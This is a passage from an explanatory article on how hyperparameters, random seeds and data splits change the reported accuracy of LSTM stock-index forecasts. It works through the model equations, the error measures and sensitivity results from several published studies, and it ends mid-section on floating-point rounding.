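# Reproducibility of neural-network stock forecasts: how hyperparameters, random seeds and data splits change reported accuracy

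## How a neural network forecasts a stock price, and how the forecast is scored

Neural networks are statistical models made of layers of simple numerical units. Researchers have long used them to forecast the prices of shares and stock indices from past data. They usually use the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a price series one day at a time and carries a memory from each day to the next. Papers typically end by reporting that the network forecasts more accurately than some older method. In *Financial Time Series Forecasting with Deep Learning*, Sezer, Gudelek and Ozbayoglu (2019) reviewed fifteen years of such papers and found that deep networks (those with several layers) did better than older machine-learning methods in the vast majority of them.

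The reported accuracy of a neural-network stock forecast depends partly on how good the method is, but also on the settings the researcher chose, the random numbers the software drew, the test period and the error measure. Following one forecast from the raw prices to the final score shows where each of these has an effect.

### From prices to input windows

*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) forecasts the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, using daily data from January 2006 to July 2025. For each day $t$, the network receives a list $x_t$ of nine numbers: the closing level $y_t$, five market and economic indicators (among them expected volatility and the unemployment rate), and three technical indicators, which summarise recent price movements. The researcher chooses both the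 inputs and what to forecast. Another team might use prices alone, or forecast the return, which is the percentage change from one day to the next, instead of the level.

Sitaula and Opitz next split the days in date order, with the first 80%, about 3,840 days, for training and the last 966 or so for testing. The last tenth of the training period becomes a validation set. They fit the network on the remaining training days, use the validation set to choose between versions of it, and measure the final accuracy on the test set. They rescale every input by its average and standard deviation, computed from the training days only. Computing these from the whole series would bring information about the test period into training, which researchers call leakage.

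The network receives the data in short overlapping windows. With a window of length $L$, one training example is

$$X_t = (x_{t-L+1}, \dots, x_t), \quad \text{with target } y_{t+1}.$$

When $L = 5$, one example pairs the inputs from Monday to Friday with the following Monday's close. The window then slides forward by one day. The window length $L$ is a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher fixes before training starts.

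### Inside the LSTM

An LSTM processes the window one day at a time and updates two lists of numbers each day. The cell state $c_t$ is the memory, and the hidden state $h_t$ is the part of the memory that the network passes on as output. Both lists have $m$ entries, where $m$ is the number of hidden units, another hyperparameter. In the equations below, each $W$ contains weights and each $b$ contains biases, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

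$$f_t = \sigma(W_{xf}x_t + W_{hf}h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

This is the forget gate. For each entry of the memory, it gives the fraction of yesterday's value to keep.

$$i_t = \sigma(W_{xi}x_t + W_{hi}h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

The input gate has the same form, with its own weights, and gives the fraction of new material to let in.

$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(W_{xc}x_t + W_{hc}h_{t-1} + b_c)$$

The new material itself is this candidate memory, which combines today's inputs with yesterday's output.

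$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$

The new memory is the old memory multiplied by the forget gate, plus the candidate multiplied by the input gate. If an entry was 0.8 yesterday, the forget gate is 0.9, the candidate is −0.5 and the input gate is 0.2, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62.

$$o_t = \sigma(W_{xo}x_t + W_{ho}h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

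The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of each memory entry goes into the hidden state. After the last day of the window, the network computes the forecast as a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries plus a constant: $\hat y_{t+1} = W_{hy}h_t + b_y$.

The key feature of the design is the addition in the equation for $c_t$, which lets more of the training signal reach earlier days. In older recurrent networks, that signal passes back through the same weights repeatedly, so it tends to shrink to almost nothing or grow uncontrollably.

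Even for a small LSTM with nine inputs and 30 hidden units, the equations above contain 4,831 adjustable weights and biases, more than the number of training days. Many different sets of values can therefore fit the same history about equally well, and the set that training arrives at depends partly on chance.

### Training, and where random numbers enter

Training looks for weights that make the average squared error on the training examples small:

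$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots + e_N^2}{N},$$

where $e_i$ is the error on example $i$, the actual close minus the forecast, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases together. The method is gradient descent. The software works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, tracing the effect back through the days of the window (backpropagation through time). It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}$, and repeats this thousands of times. The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. Optimisers such as Adam are variants of this rule that adapt the step for each weight.

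Training starts from random weights. PyTorch, a widely used software library, draws every weight and bias of an LSTM with $m$ units from a uniform distribution between $-1/\sqrt{m}$ and $1/\sqrt{m}$, or about ±0.18 for 30 units. At each training step, the software normally computes the gradient on a small random batch of the training examples. Many researchers also use dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at each step to keep the network from relying too heavily on a few of them. Two training runs that differ only in these random draws generally finish with different weights and so produce slightly different forecasts.

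All the random draws come from a generator started from a single number, the random seed. *When Directional Accuracy Lies* (Cheung, 2026) uses a large pretrained forecasting model instead of an LSTM, but the seed is fixed the same way for both. It has to be set for Python, its numerical library, the deep-learning library, the graphics processor and the routine that shuffles the data, before the new weights get their first values. Even then, the graphics processor introduces some tiny variation.

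With the seed fixed, anyone who runs the same code on the same data should get the same numbers. The result is then reproducible in the sense of the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), whose committee expected almost bit-for-bit agreement in many such cases. Replicability is a stronger requirement, met when a study with new data or, in the wording of the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Research*, "other new computational methods" supports the same conclusion. Older computing papers may use the two words the other way round, because the Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions only in 2020, with *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. A stock forecast that relies on a lucky seed is reproducible, since it gives the same misleadingly low error every time, but a rival method may do better with the next seed.

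### Choosing a model and testing it

If a network trains for too long, it starts to fit chance patterns in the training period, and its forecasts for other periods get worse. Researchers therefore check the error on the validation set after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and stop training when it has not improved for a set number of epochs. They repeat this for other configurations (complete sets of hyperparameters) and keep the one that does best on the validation set.

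*LSTM-ARIMA as a Hybrid Approach in Algorithmic Investment Strategies* (Kashif and Ślepaczuk, 2024) also forecasts the S&P 500 with an LSTM. Its design differs from Sitaula and Opitz's at nearly every step, though both are defensible.

| Choice | Sitaula and Opitz | Kashif and Ślepaczuk |
|---|---|---|
| Daily inputs | Close, five market and economic indicators, three technical indicators | Close, volatility, trading volume |
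| Window length | 5 days | 7, 14 or 21 days |
| Division of the data | One split by date | Repeated windows of 1,000 training, 250 validation and 250 test days |
| Network size | One to three layers, 5 to 200 units each | One or two layers, 25 to 500 units |
| Learning rate | 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 | 0.01 or 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 4, 8 or 16 | 32 |
| Search | All 27 combinations of three optimisers, three learning rates and three batch sizes | 20 random draws from at least 216 combinations |
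| Selection rule | Result on the validation set | Of the five lowest validation losses, the configuration whose risk-adjusted return differs least between training and validation data |

In the random search, chance also affects which configurations the researcher tries. Once the choice of configuration is final, the researcher runs the network on the test set and reports the score.

### The measures

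The most common score is the root mean squared error,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots + e_n^2}{n}},$$

where $e_i$ is now the error on test day $i$. It gives the typical size of an error in the units of the target, here index points. Squaring gives large errors extra weight: one miss of 100 points counts as much as four misses of 50. The mean absolute percentage error,

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\left(\frac{|e_1|}{y_1} + \frac{|e_2|}{y_2} + \dots + \frac{|e_n|}{y_n}\right),$$

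puts each miss in proportion to the price. A miss of 50 points is 1% when the index stands at 5,000 and 2% when it stands at 2,500.

Many papers add the Pearson correlation between forecasts and outcomes,

$$R = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)(\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2 \sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages. It equals 1 when the two series lie exactly on a rising straight line. It takes no account of a constant error, so subtracting 500 points from every forecast leaves $R$ unchanged.

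Directional accuracy ignores the size of the error altogether. It is the share of forecasts with the right sign, which *Liquid Neural Network Models for Natural Gas Spot Price Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) defines as

$$\text{DA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}[\text{sign}(r_i) = \text{sign}(\hat r_i)],$$

with $r_i$ the actual return, $\hat r_i$ the predicted one, and $\mathbb{I}$ equal to 1 when the signs match and 0 otherwise. It is tempting to compare this figure with the 50% of a coin toss. But if the market rises on 54% of the test days, a rule that predicts a rise every day scores 54% without using any data, and for this reason Cheung subtracts the score of the always-up rule from that of the model.

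The Sharpe ratio scores the returns from trading on the forecasts. It is the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe deposit would earn) divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Multiplying a daily ratio by $\sqrt{252}$, for the 252 trading days in a year, converts it to an annual ratio. Some researchers use variants. Kashif and Ślepaczuk, for instance, divide the annual return by its standard deviation without subtracting the risk-free rate.

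### Why daily prices are a hard case

If investors could tell today that a share would be worth more tomorrow, they would buy it today, and the price would rise at once. Competition of this kind removes most of what is predictable from one day to the next, and leaves a series close to a random walk:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise with an average of zero. The obvious forecast for such a series is $\hat y_{t+1} = y_t$, tomorrow's price equals today's. This is the persistence forecast, or naive forecast, and on a true random walk nothing beats it. Take any forecast $f$ that uses only what someone could know on day $t$, and let $\sigma^2$ now stand for the variance of the noise. The expected squared error is

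$$E\left[(y_{t+1} - f)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + (f - y_t)^2.$$

No forecaster can reduce the first term. The second is the error added by forecasting anything other than today's price, so it is zero only for persistence. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) conclude in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that any advantage over persistence on a random walk is due only to chance, which a large enough dataset should reveal.

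Real prices are not exactly a random walk, partly because they drift upwards over the years. But Nau points out in *Notes on the random walk model* that the drift of stock prices is very hard to estimate because it is so small beside the typical daily step. For example, an index at 5,000 that grows by 8% a year drifts by about 1.6 points a day, while its daily moves might have a standard deviation of 50 points. An estimate of the annual growth rate from ten years of such data would have a standard error of about five percentage points. Even adding the exact drift to the forecast would lower the RMSE by less than 0.03 points.

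So a network that has learned to keep its squared error small will mostly forecast a price very close to today's, as will any other sensible model, and their RMSEs will all be close to that of persistence. Such forecasts look very accurate on a chart because the forecast line is nearly the price line moved one day to the right. Hewamalage and colleagues note that people notice the small horizontal gap between the two lines, although the error is the vertical gap.

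The correlation $R$ also makes a persistence forecast look accurate. If the index level varies over the test period with a standard deviation of 700 points and the daily noise is 50 points, persistence alone has an $R$ of about $\sqrt{1 - 50^2/700^2}$, or 0.997. A forecast can therefore reach an $R$ above 0.99 on price levels without any information about tomorrow's change.

### From a forecast to a trade

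Kashif and Ślepaczuk use a threshold rule to turn forecasts into trades. If the forecast for tomorrow is above today's price, the strategy buys the index (a long position). If it is below, the strategy bets on a fall (a short position) or, in a more cautious version, holds nothing.

Suppose an index closes at 5,000, and one network forecasts 5,001 for the next day while another forecasts 4,999. The index then closes at 5,040, so the errors are 39 and 41 points, and the two networks score almost the same on any measure based on the size of the error. But a trader who bought the index on the first forecast would have gained 0.8%, and one who shorted it on the second would have lost 0.8%. The forecasts differed by 0.04% of the index, while the returns differed by 1.6 percentage points. Training the same network with two different random seeds could well produce forecasts that far apart.

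The problem persists in a longer test. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) points out that squared error is aimed at the average outcome and does not directly reward correct signs. Suppose the index stays near 5,000, its daily moves are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 50 points, and every forecast is exactly one point above or below today's price. If the chance of a correct sign does not depend on the size of the move, the long-run results are as follows.

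| Signs correct | RMSE (points) | Average daily return, long or short |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.80 | −0.80% |
| 45% | 50.09 | −0.08% |
| 50% | 50.01 | 0.00% |
| 55% | 49.93 | +0.08% |
| 100% | 49.21 | +0.80% |

When directional accuracy rises from 45% to 55%, the RMSE changes by 0.16 points, or about a third of one per cent. The annual Sharpe ratio rises from roughly −1.3 to +1.3, assuming a zero risk-free rate and no trading costs.

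Forecasting larger moves would not lower the RMSE much either. Zhang (2024), in *Movement Prediction-Adjusted Naive Forecast*, derived the best fixed step to add to or subtract from today's price when a share $p$ of the predicted signs is correct. This step is $(2p - 1)$ times the average absolute move, and it lowers the mean squared error by about $(2p - 1)^2$ times the square of that average move. For $p = 0.55$, $(2p - 1)^2$ is 0.01. In the example above, the best step would lower the RMSE only from 50 to 49.84, although trading on the same signs would earn about 20% a year before costs.

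## How hyperparameters and network architecture change the result

Changing one hyperparameter and retraining the network moves nearly every forecast a little. Uzzal and Ślepaczuk (2023), in *The performance of time series forecasting based on classical and machine learning*, measured how much this changes the forecast error. They trained an LSTM on S&P 500 closing levels from January 2000 to June 2016, tested it on the next 1,005 days, then changed one setting at a time. With the original settings, the RMSE was 37.40 index points.

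| Setting | Original value | RMSE after a change (index points) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01: 68.94; 0.0005: 34.98; 0.0001: 66.63 |
| Batch size | 64 | 32: 43.77; 128: 55.94; 256: 102.36 |
| Hidden units | 30 | 10: 84.14; 50: 47.12; 100: 35.28; 300: 58.65 |
| Epochs | 100 | 50: 49.53; 150: 41.95; 300: 76.57 |
| Loss function | Squared error | Huber: 44.95; absolute error: 52.31; log-cosh: 60.71 |
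| Optimiser | Adam | RMSprop: 118.99; Adagrad: 209.69; plain gradient descent: 309.12 |
| Activation function | tanh | ELU: 76.30; ReLU: 242.18; sigmoid: 254.64 |

The worst of the 23 versions had almost nine times the error of the best. ARIMA, a linear model that forecasts from recent price changes and its own recent errors, did better than all of them, with an RMSE of 27.23.

The errors probably vary so widely because the network had to forecast index levels higher than any in its training data. The S&P 500 did not close above 2,131 in the training period, but it reached 3,386 in the test period. Two networks that fit the training range equally well can produce quite different forecasts above it.

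Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Uzzal and Ślepaczuk give one result per setting and mention no repeated runs. The error falls from 84 to 37 points as the network grows from 10 to 30 units, then rises to 47 at 50 units and falls to 35 at 100. There is no obvious reason why 50 units should be worse than both 30 and 100.

### What each setting does

To see the effect of the learning rate $\eta$, consider a single weight $\theta$ with the loss $a\theta^2/2$, so that its best value is zero. One step of gradient descent gives

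$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta a)\,\theta.$$

If $\eta a = 0.01$, the weight covers 1% of the remaining distance per step and needs about 230 steps to cover 90% of it. If $\eta a$ is greater than 2, every step overshoots zero and leaves the weight further from it than before. A network has thousands of weights with different values of $a$, so no single rate suits them all. Noisy prices make the choice harder, because a high rate makes the weights follow the noise in each batch, and a low one may leave them only partly trained when training stops. The table fits this pattern, with the lowest errors at 0.0005 and 0.001. Kashif and Ślepaczuk's random search included only 0.01 and 0.0001 as options.

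The same learning rate also produces different step sizes under different optimisers. Plain gradient descent barely changes a weight whose gradient is small, whereas Adam often changes it by an amount close to the learning rate. Uzzal and Ślepaczuk used a rate of 0.001 for all four optimisers, so plain gradient descent's error of 309 points may only mean that it needed a higher rate. Changing one setting at a time does not reveal such interactions.

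The batch size $B$ is the number of examples in each gradient calculation. If the gradients of single examples have standard deviation $s$, their average has a standard deviation of about $s/\sqrt{B}$. Cutting the batch from 32 to 16 makes each gradient about 41% noisier. It also doubles the number of steps per epoch, from about 31 to 62 with 1,000 training days. In the test by Uzzal and Ślepaczuk, the network with batch size 256 took a quarter as many steps as the original one in the same 100 epochs, so it may have been undertrained.

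Dropout at rate $p$ switches off each unit with probability $p$ and usually divides the surviving outputs by $1-p$, so the average stays the same. This multiplies every output by a random factor with variance $p/(1-p)$, which makes it harder for the network to memorise chance patterns, but too much dropout also hides real ones. Döbelt (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series*, also applied dropout to the inputs. Without it, a network that received economic data alongside stock returns overfitted severely, and its training loss fell rapidly while its validation loss got worse.

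The number of units and layers determines how complex a pattern the network can represent. Each layer after the first takes the hidden states of the layer below as its inputs. With the three daily inputs that Kashif and Ślepaczuk use, one LSTM layer of 25 units has 2,900 weights and biases, and two layers of 500 units have about three million. Their search covers both extremes, and either network is trained on 1,000 days of data. A bigger network can fit more of the noise in that data, so it depends more on dropout and early stopping to prevent this.

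A longer input window gives the network more history, but the training signal must travel back through more days. Training converges less easily on long inputs, which is partly why Döbelt used 60 days of returns instead of the 240 used in an earlier study by Fischer and Krauss.

The loss function defines what counts as a good forecast. Squared error is lowest when the network forecasts the mean of the possible outcomes, and absolute error when it forecasts their median. Michańków, Sakowski and Ślepaczuk (2022), in *LSTM in Algorithmic Investment Strategies on BTC and S&P500 Index*, replaced both with a loss that depends on trading profit:

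$$\text{MADL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{sign}(R_i \hat R_i)\,|R_i|,$$

where $R_i$ is the actual return and $\hat R_i$ the forecast. This mean absolute directional loss is minus the average return from buying on positive forecasts and shorting on negative ones. Its drawback is that a small change in a forecast usually leaves the sign as it was, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow. Michańków and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is not easy to optimise.

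In the daily S&P 500 test from 2017 to 2020, a long-short strategy returned 0.44% a year with squared error and 6.13% with the new loss, while the index returned 13.39%. The number of trades fell from 1,014 to 168. For Bitcoin, the return rose from 182% to 190% a year, against 132% for buying and holding. The squared-error network for Bitcoin made only four trades in four years, so its advantage over buying and holding came from the timing of those four trades.

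### Trading results under small changes

Kashif and Ślepaczuk tested how much small changes in dropout and batch size affect trading results. They used daily data for the S&P 500, the British FTSE 100 and the French CAC 40 from January 2000 to August 2023. Their walk-forward test moves the training, validation and test windows forward together. For the S&P 500, this gives 19 test periods, the first starting in January 2005 and the last slightly shorter than the others. They included trading costs of 0.1%.

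Their main score is the modified information ratio,

$$\text{IR}^{**} = \frac{\text{ARC}}{\text{ASD}} \times \frac{|\text{ARC}|}{\text{MD}}.$$

ARC is the compound annual return, ASD is the annual standard deviation of returns, and MD is the maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak. Buying and holding the S&P 500 returned 7.52% a year with a standard deviation of 19.58% and a maximum drawdown of 56.78%, so its score is $0.0752^2/(0.1958 \times 0.5678) = 0.0509$, or 5.09%.

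The annual return appears twice in the formula, so doubling it quadruples the score if the risk stays the same. A long-short strategy always holds a full position, either long or short, so its standard deviation stays close to that of the index whatever the forecasts are. Differences in score between settings therefore come from the return and the drawdown.

The plain LSTM with the long-short strategy produced the following annual returns, with the modified information ratio in brackets (both in per cent).

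| Setting | S&P 500 | FTSE 100 | CAC 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case (dropout 0.075, batch size 32) | 6.71 (3.87) | 2.28 (0.67) | 3.56 (0.97) |
| Dropout 0.05 | 5.42 (2.13) | 4.96 (2.15) | −1.34 (−0.13) |
| Dropout 0.1 | 12.00 (15.57) | 5.96 (4.39) | 1.75 (0.22) |
| Batch size 16 | 0.72 (0.04) | 6.53 (5.40) | −1.50 (−0.19) |
| Batch size 64 | 2.26 (0.49) | 2.28 (0.46) | 3.82 (1.43) |
| Buy and hold | 7.52 (5.09) | 2.39 (0.66) | 3.52 (0.98) |

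On the S&P 500, the LSTM's score is below that of buy-and-hold in the base case, three times that of buy-and-hold with dropout of 0.1, and practically zero with a batch size of 16. The highest return is about 17 times the lowest. Because the score uses the square of the return, this becomes a ratio of nearly 280, and the better version's smaller drawdown raises it to about 385.

Kashif and Ślepaczuk conclude that the strategies are not robust to changes in hyperparameters. But they report one result per setting and mention neither random seeds nor repeated runs. Write the return from setting $h$ as $\mu_h + \varepsilon_h$, where $\mu_h$ is the average over all possible seeds and $\varepsilon_h$ is the luck of the particular run. The difference between two settings is then

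$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2) + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2),$$

and one run of each cannot separate the two parts. The random search may have added more luck, since it is not clear whether it drew new configurations for each altered setting.

There are good reasons to doubt that the settings caused the differences. In a layer of 50 units, dropout of 0.075 switches off an average of 3.75 units per step, and dropout of 0.1 switches off 5. It would be surprising if such a small change alone raised the return from 6.71% to 12%. The direction of the effect also varies by index. Dropout of 0.1 gave a higher return than the base case on the S&P 500 and the FTSE 100 but a lower one on the CAC 40, while a batch size of 16 helped only on the FTSE 100.

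Strategies with no skill would show a similar spread. If a strategy tossed a coin each day to decide whether to buy or short the S&P 500, its average annual return over the 18.6-year test would have a standard deviation of about $19.6/\sqrt{18.6}$, or 4.5 percentage points. Among five such strategies, the expected gap between the best and the worst is about 10.6 points before costs. The gap in the S&P 500 column is 11.3 points. In the FTSE 100 and CAC 40 columns it is 4.3 and 5.3 points, less than coin tosses would typically produce.

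The same settings also change which method performs better. Kashif and Ślepaczuk test a hybrid model, an LSTM that receives the errors of an ARIMA model as an extra input. In the base case, the hybrid has a higher modified information ratio than the plain LSTM in all six comparisons (three indices, each with a long-only and a long-short strategy). With the altered settings, it has the higher ratio in only 11 of 24. On the S&P 500, dropout of 0.1 lowers the hybrid's long-short return from 8.92% to −2.5% but raises the plain LSTM's.

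Of the five settings, the base case gave the hybrid its best result in five of the six comparisons, but never did so for the plain LSTM. The headline comparison therefore used values that suited the hybrid. Kashif and Ślepaczuk do not explain why they chose these values, a dropout of 0.075 and a batch size of 32.

### One network or two?

The long-only results on the S&P 500 look odd beside the long-short ones. A batch size of 16 gives the plain LSTM its worst long-short result but its best long-only result, with a return of 5.37% and a score of 11.46%. If the same network produced both, the daily returns before costs would have to satisfy

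$$r_{\text{long-short}} = 2\,r_{\text{long-only}} - r_{\text{index}}.$$

When the model forecasts a rise, both strategies earn the index return. When it forecasts a fall, the long-only strategy earns nothing and the long-short strategy earns minus the index return. The equation holds in both cases.

The results of Michańków and colleagues fit this equation closely. In their hourly S&P 500 test, the long-only strategy returned 5.54% a year. Adjusted for compounding, the equation then gives a long-short return of −2.69%, which is the figure they report. They also varied four settings on each of two assets. In all eight cases, the values tested rank in the same order by return for the long-only and long-short strategies.

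In the study by Kashif and Ślepaczuk, the order differs between the long-only and long-short strategies. Trading costs could be part of the reason, because it is not clear whether they charge a switch from long to short as one trade or two. Their regressions of strategy returns on index returns are a better way to check whether both strategies use the same signals, since costs barely affect the slope, or beta. If the signals are the same, the long-short beta should be twice the long-only beta, minus one.

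| Model | S&P 500: implied, reported | FTSE 100: implied, reported | CAC 40: implied, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.11, 0.13 | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| LSTM | −0.09, −0.11 | 0.27, 0.39 | 0.13, −0.16 |
| Hybrid | −0.35, −0.14 | 0.18, 0.01 | 0.04, −0.07 |

ARIMA, which has no random starting weights, passes the check on all three indices. The LSTM fails it on the FTSE 100 and the CAC 40, and the hybrid fails it on all three, so in those cases the two strategies must have used forecasts from different networks. This may be because the selection rule compares risk-adjusted returns on the training and validation data. Those returns depend on the strategy, so the rule could select a different configuration for each.

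For the LSTM on the S&P 500, the betas don't show whether a single network produced both the long-only and long-short results. At a batch size of 16, one network could have produced both. Ignoring costs, the long-only return implies a long-short return of about 0.5%, and the reported figure is 0.72%. If there was only one network, the index rose on balance on the days when the network forecast a fall, so the long-only strategy missed those gains and the long-short strategy lost money on them. For the base case, the same calculation gives −2.9%, but the reported figure is 6.71%. Either the way costs were charged explains that gap, or there were two networks.

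### Other sensitivity tests from Warsaw

Michańków and colleagues tuned their network only on the first window of data and kept the chosen settings for the rest of the test. They then used hourly data to test four of the settings at half and double their tuned values. The table gives the annual long-short return in per cent for the halved, tuned and doubled values, in that order.

| Setting | Tuned value | Bitcoin | S&P 500 |
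|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.02 | 29.13, 37.28, 58.26 | −0.45, −2.69, −1.43 |
| Input length (hours) | 20 for Bitcoin, 14 for S&P 500 | −60.61, 37.28, 19.49 | 6.02, −2.69, 2.65 |
| Training length (hours) | 1,371 for Bitcoin, 948 for S&P 500 | −40.19, 37.28, 8.35 | 3.03, −2.69, 8.04 |
| Batch size | 80 | 6.67, 37.28, 54.61 | 0.76, −2.69, −5.83 |

None of these versions beat buying and holding, which returned 134.66% a year for Bitcoin and 12.50% for the S&P 500. Michańków and colleagues write that the tuned values remained the best for Bitcoin, but in their results long-short returns were higher with more dropout and with a larger batch.

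For the S&P 500, the tuned value has the lowest return in three of the four rows. These rows are weaker evidence that the tuning failed than they seem, because all four use the same tuned result, −2.69%. If that result came from one unlucky run, it would make the tuning look bad in every row.

The input length seems to have affected how often the strategy traded. When the window shrank from 14 hours to 7, the number of S&P 500 trades rose from 1,554 to 2,922, and when it grew to 28 hours, the number fell to 912. Bitcoin trades followed the same pattern, rising from 6,398 to 12,206 with the shorter window and falling to 4,616 with the longer one. The extra trades reduce returns once transaction costs are included. The long-only version with the 7-hour window made 1,461 trades in four years and returned 10.14% a year. At 0.1% per trade, the costs would come to about 37% a year.

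Anyone repeating the study would also have to guess which learning rate it used, because the model description gives 0.0015 and the table of selected hyperparameters gives 0.00015.

Simpler trading rules may be less sensitive to their settings. Uzzal and Ślepaczuk report that, in a 2020 study by Kijewski and Ślepaczuk, classical methods were significantly more robust to changes in their settings than an LSTM. The study used 20 years of S&P 500 data, and its classical methods included the moving-average crossover, a rule that typically buys when the average price over recent days rises above the average over a longer period.

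The ARIMA results of Kashif and Ślepaczuk are consistent with this. They tried a narrower range of model sizes and a different criterion for choosing among them, and the long-short return on the S&P 500 changed only from 8.66% to 9.15% and 9.52%. However, neither ARIMA nor a moving-average rule has random starting weights, so their results change only when the setting changes. An LSTM's results also change with the seed, and with only one run per setting, that variation is included in the measured sensitivity to the setting. The changes to the settings were also not equally large, since narrowing the range of ARIMA models has no effect in any window where the best model was already inside the narrower range.

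### A larger test of network depth

Döbelt tested the number of layers on a much broader set of trades. The networks forecast whether each S&P 500 stock will beat the median stock the next day. The strategy buys the ten stocks with the highest predicted chance of doing so and shorts the ten with the lowest. Döbelt repeated the test over 27 periods between 1995 and 2024, each with three years for training and validation and one for testing.

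The network has four versions. The base version receives only past returns. The others also receive information about the company's industry sector, five economic and financial series such as the oil price and expected volatility, or both. Each cell below gives the accuracy on the 20 chosen stocks, then the annual Sharpe ratio before and after trading costs.

| Layers | Base | Sector | Economic series | Both |
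|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.9%, 1.10, 0.22 | 52.3%, 1.15, 0.34 | 52.4%, 0.99, 0.27 | 52.3%, 1.15, 0.32 |
| 2 | 52.3%, 1.10, 0.30 | 52.3%, 1.29, 0.45 | 52.0%, 0.97, 0.31 | 52.3%, 1.18, 0.50 |
| 3 | 52.2%, 1.26, 0.39 | 52.5%, 1.41, 0.69 | 51.9%, 0.83, 0.16 | 52.0%, 1.06, 0.48 |
| 5 | 51.8%, 1.08, 0.24 | 52.1%, 1.26, 0.55 | not tested | 51.4%, 0.86, 0.42 |

Döbelt concludes that the accuracy and the ranking of the architectures are robust to depth, but the size of the Sharpe ratio is not. The sector version has a higher Sharpe ratio than the base version at all four depths, both before and after costs. If chance alone decided each comparison, the probability of this would be 1 in 16.

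The rest of the ranking is less stable. Before trading costs, the version with economic series always ranks below the base version. After costs, it ranks slightly above the base version with one or two layers, because it trades less. With two layers, the version with both kinds of information also ranks above the sector version.

Accuracy ranges from 51.4% to 52.5%, a difference of only 1.1 percentage points. A coin toss would score 50%, so the best version's advantage over chance (2.5 points) is almost twice the worst version's (1.4 points). The most accurate version also has the highest average daily return before costs, 0.100%, and the least accurate has the lowest, 0.065%.

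Trading costs magnify the differences in the Sharpe ratio. Döbelt charges 0.02% for each purchase or sale, and the strategy replaces many of its stocks every day. The base version with one layer earns 0.082% a day before costs and 0.023% after. When costs take more than two-thirds of the return, a modest change in the return or in the number of trades greatly changes what is left. For the sector version, the Sharpe ratio after costs doubles from 0.34 with one layer to 0.69 with three. Döbelt chose three layers for the main results because they had the best validation loss.

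These results are steadier than those of Kashif and Ślepaczuk, probably because the strategy holds 20 stocks at a time instead of betting on the direction of a single index, so individual mistakes partly cancel out. However, Döbelt reports one result for each version and mentions no repeated runs with different seeds. The Sharpe ratios mostly peak at two or three layers. Döbelt attributes the decline at five layers to the known difficulty of training deep LSTMs on long sequences, which is plausible, but other hyperparameters also differed between the versions, so depth may not be the only cause.

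## Random seeds and hardware: how much identical models differ

Researchers can measure how much luck affects a single run by training the same network several times. Two 2026 studies that did this reached seemingly opposite results. In one, on portfolio selection, five runs with the same seed had returns up to 390 percentage points apart. In the other, a benchmark of price forecasts, the seed explained 0.01% of the variation in error.

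### What a seed fixes

For a given network and software version, the seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training examples and the units that dropout switches off. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a network that scores between 91% and 94% in most runs but only 74% in one. The researcher can find the cause if they can repeat the bad run and change one source of randomness at a time, but otherwise it remains unknown.

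The random numbers produced from a seed depend on the software. The software expands the seed into a larger starting state, which for the Mersenne Twister, a common generator, consists of 624 integers and an index. Libraries may expand the seed differently or use different generators. According to Antunes (2025), in *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results*, PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister by default, while TensorFlow uses Philox. An LSTM with seed 42 will therefore start from different weights in the two libraries. Copying the generator's full state does not always solve the problem. Bertrand and colleagues found that PyTorch's version of Philox could not reproduce the original algorithm's numbers from the same state.

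The choice among good random number generators rarely affects accuracy. Antunes trained a network to recognise handwritten digits 30 times with each of seven generators. The good generators all gave about 97.4% to 97.5% accuracy, and a deliberately poor one averaged 94.4%. The main exception was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. On a pole-balancing task, results improved with the quality of the generator.

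The same seed also has different effects in different networks. An LSTM with 31 hidden units needs more initial weights than one with 30, so if all the random numbers come from one generator, every later draw shifts too.

| Source of variation | Does the seed fix it? |
|---|---|
| Initial weights, order of examples, dropout | Yes, for the same network and software |
| Configurations tried in a random search | Yes, if the search uses a seeded generator |
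| Random numbers after a change of library | No |
| Order of additions on a graphics processor | No |
| Routine that the software selects for each calculation | No |
| Rounding on a different model of processor | No |

### How two runs with the same seed diverge

The last three rows of the table matter because computers round numbers. A standard 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits, and the computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total.

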